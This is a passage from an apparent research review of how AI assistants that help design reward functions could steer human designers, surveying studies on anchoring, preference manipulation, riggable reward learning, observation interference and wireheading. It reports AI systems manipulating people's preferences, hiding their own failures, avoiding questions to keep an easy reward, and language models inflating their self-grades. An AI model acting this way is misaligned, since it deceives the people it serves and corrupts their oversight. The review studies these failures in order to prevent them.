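A slanted suggestion can contain arguments that are new to the writer, so some of this change may come from learning those arguments. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, came closer to isolating the effect of the form. In one of its two experiments, some participants read the model's arguments for standardised testing as a list before writing, and others saw them as suggestions while writing. The suggestions had the stronger influence.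 Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing unaided.

The other experiment measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand, which the 2023 study had not done. Their opinions again shifted towards the model's slant, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the slant made no difference, whether before or after they wrote. The experiment measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows how long the change lasts.

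One explanation is that a draft changes how people spend their time. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 sessions of writing with a language model. The writers spent much of their effort deciding whether to accept suggestions, which left less for developing their own ideas. They felt fully in control because they could edit anything.

These results may not apply directly to rewards. A weight of 0.3 comes without an argument, so it can't persuade the way a sentence can. But people probably have weaker views about the right number for a closeness penalty than about social media, so they have less reason to resist a suggestion. Unlike the essay writers, a designer can also train a policy, which may show that a weight is wrong.

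The safeguard works only for weights that affect behaviour in testing. In Alice's development environment, a draft with the right weights for price and stops would buy the $7 nonstop flight whether its penalty for red-eyes was 1 or 5, so she would have no reason to change the penalty. Later, the program might have to choose between a red-eye and a daytime flight that costs $4 more. It would buy the red-eye if the penalty were 1 and the daytime flight if it were 5. Anchoring is therefore likely to be most harmful for the weights that the team has tested least.

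Getting designers to think before they see a draft might help more than warning them. In an experiment with 104 Facebook users, people who did reflective writing were less likely to accept suggested privacy settings, including Facebook's own defaults. A designer could write down the behaviour they want, and which weights matter most, before asking for a draft.

### Tuning to a displayed score

A designer who sees a score on the screen can try to raise it, whether or not it measures what they care about. Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* with 353 people who designed chairs on a computer. Each person had to make chairs that were cheerful, dependable or unique. They worked for five minutes without a score, then five more with a score from 0 to 100 that changed after every adjustment.

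For about half the participants, the score was higher when the chair resembled chairs that 120 other people had designed for the same goal. For the rest, the software picked a random target for each person, so the score had nothing to do with the goal. The instructions let everyone decide how to use the score.

Participants raised the relevant score more than the random one, so the meaning of the score seems to have mattered to them. Changing a chair only to raise the random score would be steering, since that score contained no information about what makes a chair cheerful. Participants also made more and faster adjustments when they could see a score, but practice may explain that because the scored round always came last.

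The relevant score could help people by showing them what others consider cheerful, but it also rewarded them for conforming. For the third goal, a chair scored as more unique the more it looked like other people's unique chairs.

People can also defer to an answer they are shown. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI system. They changed their own answer 32.72% of the time when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed.

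The closest experiment with reward designers is the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, in which practitioners worked with or without the TAC. Their task was to follow an expert's preferences, so adjusting their rewards to raise the TAC score was mostly what they were supposed to do. The study did not test whether designers with their own aims would abandon those aims to get a higher score.

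### Training people to answer as the algorithm expects

The effects described so far are side effects, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately tried to change people's answers. When a program's model of how people compare clips is wrong, researchers can improve the model or teach people to behave as it predicts.

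The participants judged pairs of short paths for a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose it starts ten moves from the goal. Path A takes three moves, collects two coins and ends 11 moves from the goal. Path B takes three moves straight towards the goal and ends seven moves away.

| | Path A | Path B |
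|---|---|---|
| Points earned on the path | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible points from there | 50 − 11 = 39 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Total | 38 | 40 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

Someone who counts only the points earned on the path, known as its partial return, prefers A, while someone who judges by regret prefers B. If a person chooses B, a program that assumes people judge by partial return must either treat the choice as a mistake or infer that coins are worth little.

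Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards judging paths by partial return or by regret, each with random assignment and a control group. In the first, they displayed the partial return or regret of each path without telling people to use it. In the second, they trained people to calculate one of the quantities and apply it. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

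| Method | Intended rule | People (method / control) | Did answers move towards the rule? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displayed numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
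| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Question wording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column is less certain than the one before it because it relies on reading plots of how often the learned reward led to near-optimal driving. Displaying the numbers is impractical outside an experiment, since calculating them requires the true reward. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new task tired people out.

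Changing the question can have unintended effects. In a version of the task with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" so that people would judge each path by the points it earned and where it happened to end up. Answers moved only slightly in that direction, but they moved significantly towards judging the quality of the decision.

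Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how a person expresses their underlying reward, not the reward itself. In their experiments this was true by design, because they had taught every participant how many points each thing was worth. The experiments therefore can't show whether the methods would change what people want when they start with their own preferences. A passenger who has learned to judge each clip by its immediate outcome may stop reporting that a pleasant drive was heading into a traffic jam.

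The case for this kind of training is that a clear question is easier to interpret than a vague one. For example, someone judging outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while someone judging decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake. Both answers are true, and a program can use both if it has information about which question each person was answering. The training does more harm if the program treats an answer about outcomes as everything the person wants.

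### Was there a prior want to distort?

An assistant can distort what a designer wants only if the designer wanted something definite before the assistant got involved. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic gave a reason to doubt that the designer did. They found that people often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. Their explanation was that people partly construct their preferences when asked, and that the preference they construct depends on the question.

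A reward designer could show the same pattern. Alice might choose a red-eye over a daytime flight that costs $4 more, then set a slider for the red-eye penalty to $6. An assistant that asked for choices and one that offered sliders would infer different rewards, though neither would have misread her. On this view, no form of help is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw on related research to argue that human feedback is more like a survey response than a reading of a stable preference. In some of the studies they cite, people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system.

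On the other view, reflection uncovers what a person wanted all along. Alice already disliked red-eyes, and a question about them only brought the dislike to mind. This fits how people often recognise at once that the behaviour in an edge case is wrong. It also fits the EvalGen user who realised that a rule against hashtags should cover the names inside them.

Both accounts probably hold for different parts of the same reward. Nearly everyone wants a car to avoid hitting pedestrians, and no arrangement of clips is likely to change that. But few people have a settled view of how many seconds of delay an extra ten centimetres of clearance is worth, so the menu, the draft or the first few scenes may largely determine their answer. Reward functions need exact numbers for these trade-offs, so the form of help can influence them more than it can a general statement of aims.

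### An experiment that would detect steering

No published study seems to have tested reward designers for steering directly. A suitable experiment could run as follows:

1. Before getting any help, designers describe the behaviour they want and rate a set of clips.
2. The researchers randomly assign each designer one form of help. For example, everyone sees the same 20 scenes, but in a different order, or starts from a different draft.
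3. The designers finish their rewards, and the researchers train a policy on each one and record how it behaves in 100 new scenes.
4. Some weeks later, the designers see the scenes, menus and drafts that the other groups saw. They then choose between unlabelled videos of policies from their own group and from the others.

To isolate anchoring, the researchers could use two drafts that produce identical behaviour in every development scene but differ in a weight that none of those scenes tests. Both drafts would then give designers the same information about the system's behaviour. If designers' final weights still differed according to which draft they received, the drafts must have steered them.

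The researchers should compare behaviour instead of weights, since two rewards with very different numbers can lead to the same driving. Designers will also differ for their own reasons, so a useful measure is

steering = disagreement between groups − disagreement within groups

where disagreement is the average share of new scenes in which two designers' policies act differently. If two designers with the same draft disagree in 30% of scenes, and two with different drafts disagree in 45%, the drafts account for 15 percentage points.

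Such a study might need many people. Jakesch and colleagues measured an opinion change of about 0.2 standard deviations. A two-group experiment needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, or about 63 per group for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. With only 11 people, as in the Lunar Lander study, the effect would have to be at least 1.7 standard deviations. Researchers could recruit enough people online for simple tasks with sliders, but probably not enough robotics experts.

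The final step distinguishes two kinds of steering. If designers from every group prefer the same behaviour once they have seen everything, the help steered the groups that had asked for something else away from a preference they can recognise as their own. If each group still prefers the behaviour its own help led to, the form of help has created or entrenched a preference. The team then couldn't use the designers' endorsement to decide which form is better and would need another reason for its choice, such as the views of the people who will share the road with the car.

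## When the assistant has a reason to influence the answer

The order of scenes or the numbers in a draft can unintentionally influence a designer's answers. This influence would be harder to prevent if the assistant's objective scored some answers higher than others, because a capable assistant would then tend to find ways of getting those answers.

He and Dragan write that their robot "proactively influences the future evidence" it gathers from the designer. The robot does this only by choosing the scene, and the formula for information gain has no term that favors answers supporting a particular candidate reward.

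### Why questions cannot tilt an accurate belief on average

In the merging example, the assistant gives even odds to overtaking and dropping back, and the designer's answer is right 90% of the time. The assistant expects each answer half the time, and its belief in overtaking would then be 0.9 or 0.1. The expected belief is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

which is where it started. The same holds for any question and any starting belief:

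Σ P(answer) × P(w | answer) = P(w)

Each term on the left is the probability that w is the true reward and the designer gives that answer, so summing over the answers gives the probability of w. Well-chosen questions can move the belief towards the truth faster, but they can't push it towards a particular candidate on average.

The argument requires a correct designer model. Suppose the screen always shows overtaking first, and anchoring makes the designer pick it 90% of the time whatever they want. If the assistant still assumes that answers are right 90% of the time, its expected belief in overtaking becomes

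0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

although the answers contain no information. The assistant has no incentive to cause this error, but it doesn't detect it either. Showing the options in random order would bring the average back to 0.5. The answers would still be worthless, and any single designer could still end up with the wrong reward.

Even if the assistant's model of the designer is correct, the car's behaviour can change while the assistant's average belief stays the same. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the designer wants the car to overtake rather than drop back, and the car will act on whichever preference is more probable after one question. The designer answers a plain question correctly 90% of the time. If the question is leading, a designer who wants the car to overtake always says so, but one who wants it to drop back also says "overtake" two times in seven.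 The assistant knows these rates and accounts for them when it updates its belief.

| | Plain question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the answer "overtake" | 34% | 50% |
| Belief in overtaking after that answer | 79% | 60% |
| Belief in overtaking after the other answer | 5% | 0% |
| Average belief in overtaking | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the car ends up overtaking | 34% | 50% |
| Chance that the car does what the designer wants | 90% | 80% |
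| Information gain | 0.46 bits | 0.40 bits |

An assistant that maximises information gain would ask the plain question, but one that scored higher whenever the car overtook would ask the leading question. The designer could not detect this difference from the assistant's average belief.

### Learning a reward while profiting from it

The ultimate goal in He and Dragan's work is a high true reward in deployment. This gives their assistant no reason to influence the designer's answers, because the true reward is fixed and misjudging it can only lower the score. A company can't measure the true reward, so it might instead score its assistant on how well the trained car does under the reward function the designer finally approves. The assistant would then score higher if the designer approved a reward function that was easy to do well on.

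*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents in this position, which learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. Its example is a child who can ask either parent for career advice and will adopt whatever career that parent recommends. The child would get a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor, because it is easier to succeed as a banker.

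Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who wants the highest score asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, because the agent's actions change the reward it can expect to learn. The child would ask the mother even if doing so lowered its score by 1 point under both rewards, since 9 is still more than 1. Asking the father would then be better under either reward, but asking the mother leads the child to learn the reward that gives it a higher score.

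A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. This is the expected-belief property again. A stronger condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable, requires the true reward to be a fact about the world that the agent can only discover:

P(reward | what the agent has seen) = Σ P(reward | world) × P(world | what the agent has seen)

The sum is over possible worlds, and the agent's actions do not affect the link between a world and its reward. If the child knows that both parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

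Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays in a chess game. Normally the agent gets 1 point if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. The chance that its reward favours White is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

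Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected rewards, and so the same best behaviour, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the constructed rewards can be strange. If the four combinations of parental answers are equally likely, the equivalent process assigns the worlds where both parents say "banker" a reward of 1.5 times the banker reward, minus half the doctor reward. The equivalence is useful for proofs, but it doesn't show that the agent is learning what anyone meant.

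They also trained agents on a small grid with the money one step up, a stethoscope one step down, the father one step to the left and the mother two steps to the right. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent counted each career reward at half its value. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to walk straight to the money without asking, and counted its reward as 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the doctor reward it earned −0.1, when going to the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9.

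A reward-design assistant could do the same by never proposing the scene that would lead the designer to add a demanding requirement. Its record would look good, with few revisions and a high score on the approved reward.

In another version, the four combinations of the parents' answers were equally likely. The agent asked the father because he was closer, and credited itself with 5.2 on average. Judged by the mother's answer, it earned 2.45, while an agent that always asked her earned 5.0. Armstrong and colleagues chose to treat the mother's answer as correct, which partly explains this gap. The version in which the agent refused to ask is stronger evidence, because the parents agreed in that one.

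### When the designer's wants can change

An uninfluenceable process requires that there already be a fact about what the designer wants. If designers partly form their preferences as they answer questions, there may be no such fact until the assistant has affected it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops the assumption that a person has a fixed true reward function. In its model, an action changes both the world and the person's reward function, so the same event can be good by a person's current standards and bad by the ones they will have next week.

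In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each further exposure +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three exposures give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose ratings count:

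| Objective | What the system maximises | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment as the person rates it then | Converts Bob, since the believer gives higher ratings |
| Final reward | Everything as the person rates it at the end | Converts Bob even with only one step |
| Initial reward | Everything as the person rated it at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural shifts | Ratings the person would have had without the system | Can't build on improvements due to the system, and can still cause harmful influence |
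| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time ratings, provided the person changes just as they would have without the system | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The next rating only | Favours clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Ratings under one reward function chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | An efficient policy that no version of the person rates below doing nothing | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

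The fault of initial reward is less obvious than the others, because a system that ignores future ratings seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but will hate it once he becomes one. A system that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he then rates his life at −10 at every step. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his reward, the system will keep him one and bring him back if he starts to doubt.

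Shortening the system's planning horizon removes the incentive for some kinds of influence. A system that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. But a video service that looks one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later. A longer horizon takes that loss into account, but it also gives other kinds of influence time to increase the reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, real-time reward always favours influence if the horizon is long enough and the changed person can be given a higher average reward than the unchanged one.

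ParetoUD, which they propose themselves, requires for every reward function θ the person could come to have that

expected return of the policy under θ ≥ expected return of doing nothing under θ

and then picks a policy that can't be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. In reward design, doing nothing has a clear meaning, since the designer can work unaided. An assistant would pass if the designer as they were beforehand, and as they might become after any form of help, all rated its results at least as highly as those of unaided work. It could easily pass when it reveals a car crash, but a trade-off between delay and clearance could fail because different versions of the designer may disagree.

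Carroll and colleagues intend their small examples to prove that each objective can fail, not to show how often it does. They also assume that the system knows every reward function the person might have and how each action changes it, so a real assistant would have a harder task. They point out that mathematics alone isn't enough to determine whether influence is acceptable. Bob's numbers could equally describe someone who dreads exercise and comes to love it.

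*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, and that robustness makes alignment trivial without a further standard for judging how preferences change. This is a fair objection to using ParetoUD everywhere, since it can lead to an assistant that does nothing, and few people would pay for one. But a designer still needs that further standard, and calling some influence good doesn't supply it. A company that rates its assistant by how satisfied designers are at the end of a project has in effect chosen final reward as its standard, which gives the assistant the most freedom to change the designers' minds.

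### Withholding information to help

An assistant can have a reason to influence what a person sees even when it fully shares the person's goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Each may see things the other can't. The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that leaves the person less informed than another action would have, when both actions have the same effects on the world and the immediate reward.

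An assistant that shares the person's goals often has reason to be open. In one example, the assistant installs software on a machine that keeps a log only if the assistant turns it on. The installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the person doesn't run it and gets 0. With the log, the person runs it only after a successful installation, which raises the expected value to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns the log on, even though this reveals its own failures. The system in Lang and colleagues' example learned to hide its failures instead, because it was trained on the person's judgements.

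Emmons and colleagues find three situations where interference can help:

- **The assistant knows something it can't say.** A person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics processors. The assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of the system, and it removes the others from the list. The person picks any version shown and it works.
- **The assistant needs to learn a preference.** A person has to choose between two computers built around ordinary processors. The assistant makes one look as if it had graphics processors, because the choice will then reveal which kind the person prefers. It uses the answer when it books machines for them later.
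- **The person makes mistakes.** One of two command options is better, by either 1 point or 7. The full manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary says only which option is better.

The manual example uses the same designer model as inverse reward design. With β = 1, a person who reads the summary expects a difference of 4 points and chooses correctly 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93 points. A person who reads the manual chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 points but only 73% of the time when it is 1, for an average of 3.86 points. The summary cuts mistakes from about 14% to 2%, but it adds only 0.07 points because most of the mistakes it prevents would lose only 1 point.

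For someone choosing a command, this is a small gain with no downside. But a designer setting weights would lose important information, because a weight expresses how much one thing matters compared with another, and a summary that shows only which of two drives is better leaves that out.

Emmons and colleagues prove that the first two kinds of interference are unnecessary if the assistant and the person can communicate freely. The assistant can tell the person which versions work and learn from them which processors they prefer. A reward-design assistant can usually communicate this way. It can invent a scene to learn a preference, as ReQueST does, and label the scene as invented. But explanations take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant in practice.

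What a person learns from the list also depends on whether they know the assistant's rule. Someone who knows that the list leaves out incompatible versions learns more from it than from the full list, but someone who doesn't may conclude that the missing versions no longer exist. A reward-design assistant could state its rule in a label such as "these are the 20 scenes where your reward is most likely to fail".

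In a simulation of the trade-off, a person chose among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person could see the first number for every product. The assistant could see the second number for some products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant saw none of the second numbers, hiding any product lowered the average value of the product chosen. When it saw two of them and the person chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which meant the assistant made the choice itself. When the person chose more reliably, it was best to hide fewer.

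That result depends on β. An assistant that underestimates a designer's reliability will take over decisions the designer would have made well. Emmons and colleagues tested no human participants, and they assume the assistant shares the person's goals. A designer who notices that information is missing can't easily tell a helpful assistant from one that gains by hiding it. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose any interference and let users override it.

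### Rewarding information only

The simplest safeguard is to score the assistant on what it learns, not on which reward wins or how well the trained system performs. The methods of He and Dragan and of Mindermann and colleagues already do this. However, an assistant scored this way may ask about things that hardly matter in deployment, as in the earlier choice between questions about comfort and collisions. Choosing questions by expected regret avoids this problem. It also gives the assistant no reason to prefer an easy reward, as long as the assistant calculates regret from its belief about a fixed true reward and not from the designer's final approval.

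The way a team measures information can also give the assistant a reason to influence the answer. He and Dragan's assistant uses its model of the designer to calculate the expected gain from a question before asking it. Suppose a team instead trained an assistant by trial and error to reduce its own recorded uncertainty, and the assistant assumed that every answer was right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the designer answers correctly 70% of the time when the wording is neutral, but gives the same answer 90% of the time when the wording is anchored, whatever they want. After two questions, the assistant would have an average of 0.48 bits of uncertainty left with the neutral wording and 0.26 bits with the anchored one. Training would therefore favour the anchored wording, even though the answers to it contain no information about what the designer wants. The team could prevent this by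 scoring the assistant on test designers whose goals the team already knows, but it would have to recruit them.

### Separating the assistant from the trained system

A team can also keep the system that will earn the reward from choosing the questions or recording the answers. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes an experiment on a closely related separation. Language models answered questions and graded their own answers. When the grade served as the training reward, reward rose close to its maximum while accuracy stayed low. When the grade did not control the reward, reward tracked accuracy. The experiment supports the principle but does not test it on designers, because the models inflated their own grades rather than persuading a person.

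Theory supports this conclusion. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an optimal agent that can rewire its own reward will do so if the rewired reward is higher than every genuine one. But complete separation may be hard to achieve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning theory places the source of reward outside the agent's environment, but the computer that stores the reward is part of the world a general-purpose agent acts in. This hardly matters before deployment for a simulated car that can only steer and brake, but it matters more if the assistant and the trained system are copies of one language model with access to the same files.

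Separation has a drawback even when it works. The team has to finish learning the reward before the system starts to maximise it, so if the system meets something new in use, it can't revise the reward until another round of design. Until then it acts on the designer's earlier preferences. This is close to Carroll and colleagues' initial reward and carries the same risk of locking those preferences in.

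*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Everitt and colleagues on two designs that keep a single agent but remove its incentive to tamper. In one, the agent judges every possible future by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing the function, but this design can also lock in a faulty draft.

The other safeguard uses a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an instruction to maximise the reward that people would have written and put in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can forge a letter, but the forgery is not evidence of what they would have written. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it suits reward design badly because it would discard the influence of good questions along with bad ones. Without help, participant P25 would have written the reward that left the agent at the water.

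### Fixing the designer model in advance

Before asking the first question, a team can decide how each possible answer will change the assistant's belief. This prevents the assistant from reinterpreting an inconvenient answer as a mistake. The team has to fix the whole model in advance, not just a list of answers and their meanings. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that in assistance games, the robot's update depends on the person's entire policy, because what an action reveals depends on how the person would have acted if they had wanted something else.

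The drawback is that errors stay in the model too. An assistant that must treat every answer as 90% reliable will keep moving towards 0.82 in the anchoring example, even after the team has noticed the problem. Armstrong and colleagues accept that uninfluenceable learning requires people to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, and warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

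A fixed model of how designers answer questions also creates pressure to make designers fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the wording of a question in the delivery task with random tunnels, and the results depended on which model the wording was meant to make people follow. Wording meant to make people judge each path by its change in expected return led to near-optimal driving more often than the control wording. Wording meant to make them judge by regret did better than the control only with larger sets of answers, and did the same or worse with smaller sets.

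A compromise is to allow corrections at set times, based on evidence that doesn't reveal which reward the corrections would favour. For example, the team could estimate anchoring from practice tasks with known goals, update the model, and then apply it to all the designer's answers, including earlier ones. In the anchoring example, the corrected model would give "overtake" the same 90% probability under both candidates, and the belief would return to 0.5. The designer would then have to answer again, with the options in random order.
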